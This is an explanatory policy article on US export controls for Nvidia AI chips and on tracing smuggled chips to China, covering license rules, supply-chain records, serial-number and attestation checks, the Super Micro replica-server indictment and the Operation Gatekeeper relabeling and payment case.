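# Tracing smuggled AI chips: serial numbers, the Entity List and the comparison with drug enforcement

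## How AI chips are controlled, sold and identified

AI chips are processors built for training and running artificial intelligence models in data centers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, and customers usually buy them inside servers, often eight to a machine. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the most powerful chips to China, to slow China's military and its AI industry. Many reach China anyway, through resellers, front companies and data centers in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, is responsible for finding them, along with federal prosecutors and, increasingly, the authorities in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan. People often compare this work to drug enforcement because both involve small, valuable goods and long chains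 of middlemen, though AI chips, unlike cocaine, start out as lawful products with serial numbers.

### Which chips need a license

US rules sort chips by a measure of computing speed, total processing performance or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can carry out each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation, and including it keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful just because it works with numbers half as long. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, both perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives each a TPP of roughly 15,800. The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

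The 2022 controls applied to chips that had both the equivalent of a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia promptly designed versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same computing speed. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself, and set lower limits for chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. The same round of rules extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they buy.

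In January 2025 BIS issued a much wider framework for controlling AI chips around the world, then rescinded it in May, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. So for most of the period since 2022, a genuine local buyer in Malaysia or Singapore could receive an H100 without a license, and a smuggler's first shipment could therefore look ordinary. A rule of November 2026 changed the license requirements for five countries.

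The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review license applications for China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there was a strong reason to approve them. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and a rival chip, AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. BIS now judges applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000, just above the MI325X's roughly 20,900, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

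The relaxation comes with conditions. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips over a network. The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Singapore reseller who wants to send an H200 on to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, as does a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia. Nvidia's top Blackwell chips for data centers, the B200 and B300, are too fast to qualify.

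Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the export of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, but records from a House committee marked all of them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). China also requires import licenses, and the first deliveries under them went to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in one quarter, but on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved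 AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data center sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

Before this short legal trade, an H200 in a Chinese data center was very strong evidence that somebody had broken the rules. Now some of the H200s there are lawful, and an investigator needs each chip's serial number or paperwork to tell which.

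### Why US rules reach a warehouse in Malaysia

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers exports, which are shipments out of the United States; reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. A server can therefore undergo an in-country transfer without being moved. An item shipped through one country to another counts as an export to the final destination, so a server sent from California to Shenzhen through Singapore is an export to China.

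The regulations apply to these later movements on two legal grounds. First, they cover goods of American origin "wherever located". That alone would miss many AI chips, because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. Second, the foreign direct product rule covers an advanced chip made abroad if the chip, or a major component of the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. Chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machines, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip.

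Lawyers sum this up as "the law follows the goods", but the US can claim jurisdiction abroad more easily than it can enforce its rules there. BIS can fine a foreign company from Washington, but to put a foreign reseller on trial, the Justice Department needs an indictment and usually an extradition. Under BIS's own regulations, officials who want to inspect a warehouse abroad must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur may clearly break US law and still have little to fear unless Malaysian officials take an interest.

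Renting doesn't fit these categories well, because a Chinese company that uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet never receives any goods. People have argued for years about how to control this kind of remote access.

### What a seller has to know

A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a license has broken the rules, whatever it believed at the time. The harder and much more common case is a seller whose customer diverts the chips. That seller's liability depends on knowledge, which has a broader meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, a seller knows something if the seller is certain or nearly certain of it, but also if the seller has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators may infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance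 of them.

Suppose a distributor sells 200 servers to a trading company in Bangkok, which sends them to Shenzhen. The distributor is not liable if nothing about the order looked odd. But it may be liable, even if nobody mentioned China, if the trading company had no data center and asked for the servers to go to a freight forwarder. Signs like these are red flags, which oblige a seller to inquire before going ahead. A seller can't escape this duty by deliberately avoiding information. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from talking about what the goods are for, which BIS treats as "self-blinding".

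In August 2025, prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a California company with several warning signs of smuggling. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the allegations, they set up the company 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips in question. They allegedly declared the chips as low-technology goods and named freight forwarders as the final customers. Payments came from companies that were not due to receive any goods, including about $1 million from one in China. The company also failed an end-use check, a visit by officials to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be.

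The standard's effect depends on how aggressively BIS enforces the "high probability" half of it. For years BIS mostly pursued cases of actual knowledge. In *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, Carlson (2025) sees a change in the $140 million resolution of July 2025 with Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips. BIS based its part of that settlement on what Cadence had reason to know about its Chinese customer. If BIS applied the same reading to server sales, a large seller would have good reason to look closely at a new reseller that suddenly wanted hundreds of machines. Still, the duty covers what a seller knew or avoided knowing about a particular deal. It doesn't make Nvidia answerable for every later owner of its chips, and each resale puts another unwitting company between the manufacturer and the smuggler.

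### From Nvidia to the data center

A B300 chip bound for a data center in Southeast Asia, for example, starts at a contract manufacturer in Taiwan. Nvidia owns the chip, has it mounted on a board with its own serial number, and sells the board to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The records are good at this point because Nvidia has to honor warranties, which gives it a strong reason to record which builder received which board.

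The server builder now owns the board and installs it with seven others in a chassis. It gives the finished server its own serial number and prints that number on a label. Its production records link the number to the boards inside. This link is important to investigators, who may have a single board and a shipping document that lists a server, or a server and a document that lists a board.

Some very large customers buy directly from the builder or from Nvidia, but many servers go through a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald name only a few big distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The distributor takes ownership of the servers and keeps purchase orders, invoices and transport papers. It rarely deals with the final customer and instead sells to resellers. There are a great many resellers around the world, most of them small.

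If the server leaves from an American port, the exporter or its freight forwarder must first file an electronic declaration with the US government, naming the parties, the goods, the quantity and the destination. BIS and the customs service can read these filings, but they don't identify individual machines, although exporters of used cars do have to give the vehicle identification number. If the builder assembled the server in Taiwan and ships it directly to Malaysia, nobody files a US export declaration, because nothing has left the United States. BIS may then have no record of the server unless the sale needed a license.

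The next owner is the reseller, the company that has met the customer, or says it has. It collects a signed statement about who will use the server and for what, and keeps the paperwork at its office in its own country. An honest reseller will hand over these papers when asked, but a dishonest one will have forged them or shut down. Either way, an American investigator usually needs the local government's help to see anything beyond the distributor's invoice, and for most chips the reliable records end at the first or second sale abroad.

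A lawful supply chain ends at a data center, with an inventory of what is in each rack. The data center's operator, the owner of the servers and the user of the chips may all be different. US recordkeeping rules don't require ordinary operators to keep inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald point to one exception, the Data Center Validated End User program, which requires pre-approved data centers to keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. BIS gets inventories from other operators only if it asks, and it needs some reason for suspicion before it can ask.

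### The label, the board and the key

"Serial number" can mean three different things in these cases, and they are not equally hard to fake.

The label on the outside of the server is the easiest identifier to read. An inspector can check it with a flashlight and a printed list. But it is only a sticker, so somebody can put it on another machine, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case.

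The board inside the server has its own serial number, printed on it and stored in its electronics so that the operator's software can display it. An inspector has to open the server to check the printed number, or switch the server on and trust the software that reports the stored one. The board's number is still better evidence than a sticker, because the inspector at least has a real board to examine.

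The third identifier is a unique secret key that the manufacturer puts inside each recent AI chip. To check it, an inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the computer compares the signature with a certificate from the manufacturer. Engineers call this attestation. Copying a chip's label doesn't defeat it, because the key stays inside the chip and the random number is different every time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using ordinary serial numbers as a first screen and attestation to confirm. Attestation requires a chip with power and a working connection, so it can't be used on servers in a crate. It also proves only which chip responded, so an inspector who isn't next to the machine needs another way to learn where it is.

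All three kinds of number exist for nearly every chip worth smuggling, but BIS does not routinely receive the records that link them. Nvidia can match boards and keys to its own customers, server builders can match labels to boards, and data center operators know what is in their own racks. BIS's license files list quantities, end users and total computing power. Under the application rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, an exporter calculates that total by adding up the TPP of every chip in the order. The total helps BIS judge how much computing a country is buying, but an inspector in Johor can't use it to check whether the machines in a rack are the ones that ought to be there.

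*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), said a primary problem was that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. It proposed a central registry of chips and their owners, with a report due each time somebody resold, lost or destroyed a chip. BIS would then inspect randomly chosen chips at short notice.

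The arithmetic is surprisingly kind to the inspectors. If smugglers have taken N chips out of a stock of S, each random pick has a chance of N/S of landing on a missing one. To be confident to degree p of hitting at least one, BIS needs about

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

inspections. With a million chips abroad, 10,000 of them missing and 90% confidence, that comes to 229. Repeating the exercise every six months would take about 460 checks a year, at a time when BIS was doing roughly 1,000 end-use checks a year on goods of every kind. If the stock grows to ten million and the number missing stays the same, the figure rises about tenfold, which is still manageable. The calculation assumes that an owner can't produce a convincing fake, and that the registry covers the chips that changed hands abroad. The second assumption is the weaker one, since the resellers with most to hide would be the ones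 filing the reports. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald were still recommending a registry as something for BIS to create.

Investigators have to reconstruct a smuggled chip's route after the fact, from the evidence it left. Identifiers can tie a particular server or board to a particular sale if somebody recorded which unit went to which buyer. Documents such as invoices, export declarations and end-use statements show what the parties claimed about the goods, and a false one can be a crime in itself. Payments show who really wanted the chips, because the money often comes from China even when the paperwork gives Thailand as the destination. Physical location is the most direct evidence of diversion and usually the hardest to get. An inspector can establish it by visiting, or a computer can estimate it from the time a chip takes to respond.

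## The Super Micro case and the limits of serial-number checks

The clearest public example of how a serial-number check can fail is a case that federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought in March 2026. They charged three men with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. The servers came from Super Micro, a California company that builds them around Nvidia's chips, and one of the men had helped found it. Prosecutors say the group showed the company's own auditors non-working replicas with the right labels, then prepared some of the same replicas for inspectors from the US Commerce Department.

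### What prosecutors allege

The court unsealed the indictment on March 19. The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, what to order, and Company-1 placed the orders as if the servers were for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1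 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Until then, the shipments would have looked like ordinary trade.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In March, prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers, about a fifth of that total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They gave no firm figure for any other shipments, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

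Liaw's messages matter because a criminal conviction under the export control statute requires a willful violation, a harder standard to meet than the "high probability" one that BIS can use in civil cases. In a message that Fortune (2026) quotes from the indictment, he offered to ship 512 B200 chips by February and added, "Let us run fast before May 13!" The framework that BIS issued in January 2025, and later rescinded, would have introduced new license requirements in mid-May, which may explain the date. In March the executive he was texting sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August one of the brokers sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests, and he replied with a string of sobbing emojis.

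As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases. The company had spotted red flags, but if the allegations are right, two of the people who could get around its compliance staff were part of the scheme.

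The August 2025 audit recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

Commerce Department officials followed in December with a post-shipment verification, an end-use check on goods that have already been exported. On December 18, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras at the warehouse allegedly recorded Sun and another broker putting labels and serial-number stickers on replicas and packing them in Super Micro's boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as a law firm assistant and answered questions. The Justice Department describes all this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say in its statement whether the attempt fooled anyone.

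The evidence that prosecutors highlighted in March was camera footage and private messages. Serial numbers appear in it mainly as stickers that somebody moved.

### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, according to the court docket cited by Freifeld (2026) in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He admitted the three conspiracies in the March indictment, which were to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States. A fourth count, which China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) also lists, is for obstruction of justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement itself to November 12. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors want them. He is under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for September 8, 2027.

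Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board. He is due in court on May 3, 2027. In October, Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027, so the May date may mean a further delay. Sun's plea settles his own guilt, but prosecutors still have to prove the case against Liaw, probably with Sun as a witness. The export count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two original counts carry up to five years each.

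Chang has never appeared in court. Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan and describe him as a fugitive. Taiwan is pursuing its own prosecution over a different set of servers.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, in a new version of the indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao, a Chinese executive, allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and used firms he controlled to hide who the servers were for. He too is a fugitive, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). Prosecutors now value the diverted servers themselves at more than about $2.5 billion.

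Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said in March that the defendants had deceived the company. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). It also dismissed several employees after an internal investigation (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation into $2.5 billion China AI chip*). After the December charges, it said that it had blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Megaspeed had never been a customer. Ehsan (2026), in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*, points out that this answers only the charge of selling to Megaspeed directly. It doesn't explain how so many servers left through a pass-through company.

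The prosecutors' account partly supports Super Micro, since it treats the compliance team as a target of the deception. It reflects less well on the board, because one of the alleged conspirators was a member. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and it was reportedly tightening its own checks on servers by July (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

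### How an inspection by serial number should work

An inspection starts with a list, by serial number, of the machines that should be on the site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the inspected company upload its inventory before the visit, along with its export license, end-use statement, rack map, and shipping and receiving logs. These documents help inspectors plan, but a buyer who has sold half the servers can easily supply an inventory of the other half, so inspectors need to check the site against the server builder's record of what it shipped.

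Inspectors can learn something from a visit even with a poor list. If they know only that a buyer has received a very large number of chips, they can still see whether the building is too small to hold them. Electricity is another rough check. A server with eight recent chips draws about ten kilowatts at full load, so a buyer who claims to be running 2,000 such servers needs about 20 megawatts before cooling, which is more than an ordinary warehouse has.

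The inspectors must then draw a random sample from the list. Checking machines on the floor against the list would never reveal a missing server. They should also keep the selection to themselves until they arrive.

On site, inspectors ask to see each chosen machine. They read its label, look for signs of tampering, and open some servers to compare the board numbers with the builder's records. Avellar and Grunewald would also have them check the site's equipment database and take photographs that record the time and place. After the Super Micro indictment, they added that inspectors should check their guides' credentials against names submitted in advance.

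Last, the inspectors run the machines. At a data center this is easy, because the servers are already on and each chip can prove its identity with its secret key. In a warehouse, somebody has to unpack a server, find enough power for it and start it. This takes more work, but the inspectors need to do it only for the sample.

A mismatch isn't proof of smuggling, because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Suppose inspectors open 30 eight-chip servers at a perfectly honest site a year after delivery and compare all 240 chips with the original records. If failures strike at random at that rate, the chance of finding at least one replacement is

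1 − (1 − 0.0045)^240 ≈ 66%

So inspectors need the repair records as well, or they will spend much of their time investigating broken chips.

The alleged scheme was designed to defeat the on-site comparison, which connects a serial number on a list to an actual computer. Someone had made sure that the labels matched the list, so a person checking only the labels would have had no way to know that the machines underneath couldn't compute anything.

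### Thirty servers out of two thousand

Suppose a buyer should have 2,000 servers and 200 of them, or 10%, are missing. The chance that 30 random picks all name servers that are still there is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

The size of the site barely affects the chance of detection. Thirty picks would work about as well at a site with 20,000 servers if 10% were missing. The share missing matters much more. If only 1% of the servers are gone, 30 picks will include a missing one just 26% of the time. A small sample is therefore likely to catch a buyer who has sold off a large part of the stock, but not one who has sold only a few machines.

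Now suppose the buyer has replaced each of the 200 missing servers with a correctly labeled replica. A label check would find nothing, even if inspectors checked all 2,000 servers. If they instead start up 30 servers and make each one identify itself, the replicas fail and the chance of catching the buyer goes back to 96%.

Real tests fall somewhere between these extremes, because a stand-in may pass one test and fail another. If m is the share of servers missing, s is the share of those whose stand-ins pass the test, and n is the number inspected, the chance of finding at least one gap is

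1 − (1 − m(1 − s))^n

If 10% of the servers are missing and inspectors examine 30, the chance of catching at least one stand-in is 96% if no stand-ins pass the test, 79% if half of them pass, 45% if four in five pass and zero if all of them do. When four in five pass, the inspectors would have to examine about 157 servers to get back to 96%, and it is usually cheaper to improve the test.

The alleged diversion far exceeded 10%. If nine out of ten servers are replicas, starting up two at random has a 99% chance of exposing the scheme. Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers but, if prosecutors are right, learned less than they could have by starting up two of them.

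The formula works only if the inspectors, rather than the host, choose which machines to check. The allegation that Chang helped manage the auditors' access is therefore as serious as the one about the labels.

### Checks that might catch a replica

Avellar and Grunewald assess several ways to check on exported chips that don't depend on signals from the chips. They rate each one high, medium or low. A high rating means a method is hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer with state backing, and a low one means somebody with moderate resources could defeat it alone. The ratings are their own judgment, and nobody has tested them. The last column of the table is a separate judgment, based on the Super Micro allegations.

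| Method | Rating | Main costs | Would it catch a labeled replica? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Staff time, some of which software could save | No, because nobody looks at the machine |
| On-site inspection | High | Travel, skilled staff, access to private premises | Yes, if inspectors start the machine |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Secure equipment and its installation | Probably not |
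| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | An auditor's time and the site staff's | Yes, if staff start the machine on camera |
| Random return requests | High | A chip registry, secure storage, trained embassy staff | Yes, if staff test the returned chip |

Document tracing means following a random sample of chips through their paperwork, from the manufacturer to the final building. An auditor first compares the license, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement with one another, then checks them against the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records. BIS already has the authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald couldn't determine how systematically it does. They think language models could do much of the reading.

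Their low rating seems fair for the method by itself, since prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants forged this kind of document. But forgers have less control over records that other people keep. An auditor can expose a false lease by calling the landlord, and a data center that runs thousands of AI servers has a very large electricity bill. Tracing can therefore show that a buyer never had anywhere to put a server, even though it can't show that the server is in the right place. It works best for a company's direct sales, because the reliable records run out after that.

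The high rating for on-site inspection is harder to reconcile with the case, because Super Micro's auditors visited the warehouse and were allegedly satisfied. The rating makes sense only for the stricter visit that Avellar and Grunewald describe, in which inspectors check that the equipment works.

Surprise visits would only partly solve the problem. The alleged work on the eve of the December inspection depended on knowing the date, so a team that arrived a day early might have discovered it. But Company-1 allegedly also had replicas in its warehouse in August, and an inspector who only reads labels won't detect those, even on a surprise visit. Asking the host country for permission can also reveal the visit in advance. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve physical inspections for high-risk exports because inspections take so much labor.

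A cheaper option is a directed video walkthrough, in which an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor decides where to go and which rack to open. Avellar and Grunewald worry mostly about fake footage, since AI can now generate convincing video of a data center in real time. They suggest that auditors make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just made up, and use cameras that sign their footage with a time and location.

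Those precautions address a different trick from the one in the indictment. A replica server can look real in a genuine video, and holding up a code next to it proves only that the video is live. To detect a replica, the auditor would have to ask the employee to open the server, connect it and show the identifying information it reports.

Fixed cameras do even less against replicas that are already in place, though they could record somebody taking the real servers away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses cameras in tamper-evident housings for this purpose. Avellar and Grunewald also note that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when it relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities. Chip inspectors face the same difficulty because they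 go to the address the buyer gives them.

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would pick chips by serial number and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. A chip that arrived late or showed signs of tampering would trigger an investigation.

This is probably the best method against replicas, because American officials would have the chip in hand, away from the owner's staff and lighting. They would still have to test it electronically. Avellar and Grunewald warn that somebody could move a serial number to another chip or send in a replica, so an embassy that only read the number would repeat the mistake made in the warehouse. Meeting the deadline wouldn't prove where the chip had been either, since flights within Asia are short. That is one reason Avellar and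 Grunewald would require owners to use an established carrier, whose records show where it collected the package.

The burden on chip owners looks small. A site with 2,000 eight-chip servers has 16,000 chips, and at the supercomputing center's rate it would replace about 72 of them in a normal year. Thirty return requests would add less than half that number of removals and give the same 96% chance of exposing a buyer who had lost 10% of the chips. BIS could also lend out spare chips while it had the originals. However, the replacement rate comes from A100s and H100s, and newer systems may be harder to take apart.

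The government's side is more expensive. Embassies would need secure storage and people who know how to examine an AI chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS would also need the chip registry it still lacks. Avellar and Grunewald discuss the costs of the methods in the table only in general terms, and give dollar figures only for electronic location checks based on signal delay.

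The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still not be enough, whichever method BIS chose. They would hand much of the work to private BIS-accredited auditors, under a system that doesn't exist yet. The allegation about a "friendly" auditor is a reason to design that system carefully. If exporters or their customers can choose the auditor, the most lenient auditors will get the most business. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and sending its own inspectors to repeat a few of their visits, starting with a machine that the inspectors pick and switch on themselves.

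## Operation Gatekeeper and the tracing of payments and resellers

Smugglers can defeat a serial-number check by covering the number. Workers in a New Jersey warehouse were doing this in May 2025, putting labels with an invented brand name on Nvidia boards bound for export. When federal agents seized the goods, the labels were so altered that they couldn't identify the model of 23 boards. Their investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, depended more on a tip, shipping papers, chat messages and bank transfers than on serial numbers.

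The Justice Department announced the case on December 8, 2025. Two months earlier, Houston-area businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

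The $160 million includes attempts that failed. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) puts the Houston company's actual purchases at $60 million or more. Fox, a BIS agent who used to investigate drug trafficking, wrote the affidavit against a second defendant, Benlin Yuan.

### From Houston to a New Jersey warehouse

Hsu placed his first order in October 2024, paying the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American customer, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents and found no indication in them that Lenovo took part. Lenovo says it made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his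 identity and paperwork.

The second order was for 300 baseboards carrying 2,400 chips and cost $55.6 million. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user, but the buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. In February 2025 BIS agents stopped a shipment of boards in Atlanta because its shipping information was wrong, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

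The Houston company kept buying, and Fox describes another pickup from its supplier on March 14. Perhaps nobody had warned the supplier, or investigators wanted to see where the chips would go.

Those chips went to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors say that Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owns a small technology company in Brooklyn, hired people to relabel them there. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), the affidavit against Gong, describes a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Gong allegedly used the chat to assign jobs, and paid one worker in cash or by check. The new labels carried the brand name "Sandkyan" and described the boards as adapters. Export filings used the same description for shipments that went to an air freight facility near Toronto and were probably bound for China.

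On May 10 agents heard about pallets of Nvidia goods in a New Jersey warehouse. A representative of the logistics firm that leased the warehouse told them 14 pallets were there and 26 more were coming, and gave them photographs of the boards. Two days later an undercover agent who spoke Mandarin watched two workers covering Nvidia's labels and asked why. One said it was for "export purposes" and that they had better not discuss it. The next day agents began removing the goods, worth about $30 million.

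The people expecting the shipment assumed that the undercover agent had stolen it, and they offered $1 million to get it back. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data center company, allegedly sent six people to inspect the goods first. The inspection took place on May 27 while undercover agents watched, and the $1 million arrived that day in a Houston account that the government had set up. The next morning, three trucks arrived to collect the chips, and BIS came for them too.

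As far as the public record shows, neither of the investigators' breaks, in Atlanta and New Jersey, came from bank records. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of verification methods with Avellar, told The Wire China that someone had reported the network "out of the goodness of their heart". He would like BIS to be able to reward such informants, and points to a 2025 bill in Congress that would give them a stronger incentive.

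### What the payments add

Bank records became useful once investigators had a suspect. On January 15, 2025, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on the big order. A small reseller may legitimately pass on a customer's deposit, since it rarely has millions of dollars of its own. But Hsu had told Lenovo that the customer was an AI company in Thailand, while the money came from a shipping firm in Hong Kong.

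Neither Lenovo nor Hao Global's bank was in a good position to notice that the money didn't come from the customer named to Lenovo. Lenovo had the false customer's name but was paid by Hao Global, as it would expect. The bank could see the wire from Hong Kong but had no reason to know what Hsu had told Lenovo. An investigator who gets records from both can compare them.

The $1.5 million that Fox traced directly to the Hong Kong firm is about 3% of the $50 million. To find the rest, investigators had to follow transfers back through several accounts. CyberScoop reports that Hsu received payments through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, and Fox alleges that Chinese companies also used front companies. The US attorney in Houston said that the money came from companies and individuals "that tied back to China", according to KEDT (2025).

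Another company, in the United States, was to pay the $1 million for the supposedly stolen chips. The owners' negotiator asked the undercover agent for a fictitious invoice to justify the transfer. Someone auditing that company would then have found a payment with a matching invoice, and would have had to ask whether the seller had supplied anything.

The alleged conspirators themselves worried about bank records. After BIS detained the goods, one of them circulated a document comparing two cover stories. In the first, a Colorado company had sold the chips to Yuan's firm, but the document described that company as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". In the second, a Singapore company would take its place, but BIS might then look for the Singapore company's records in SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. Both stories still lacked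 contracts and purchase orders. Yuan allegedly replied that the dates on some papers were wrong and that BIS would surely have doubts.

A past bank transfer is much harder to invent than a contract, because banks at both ends keep their own records.

American banks also have to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial-crime unit. In a joint notice in November 2023, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to mark reports about possible export evasion with a shared search term, so that agents could find them among the millions that banks file each year. The notice listed little or no web presence as one warning sign. Smugglers can easily fix that, and the document about cover stories suggested building a simple website for the Colorado company. It is harder to explain a payment from someone with no part in the sale, or a huge hardware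 order from a company in another line of business.

Banks still have limited information about what a payment is for. A transfer may describe the goods only as "equipment", and a bank clerk can't tell a controlled server from an uncontrolled one by its price. Neither affidavit mentions a bank report, but federal law generally forbids officials to disclose one, so banks may have helped without the public knowing.

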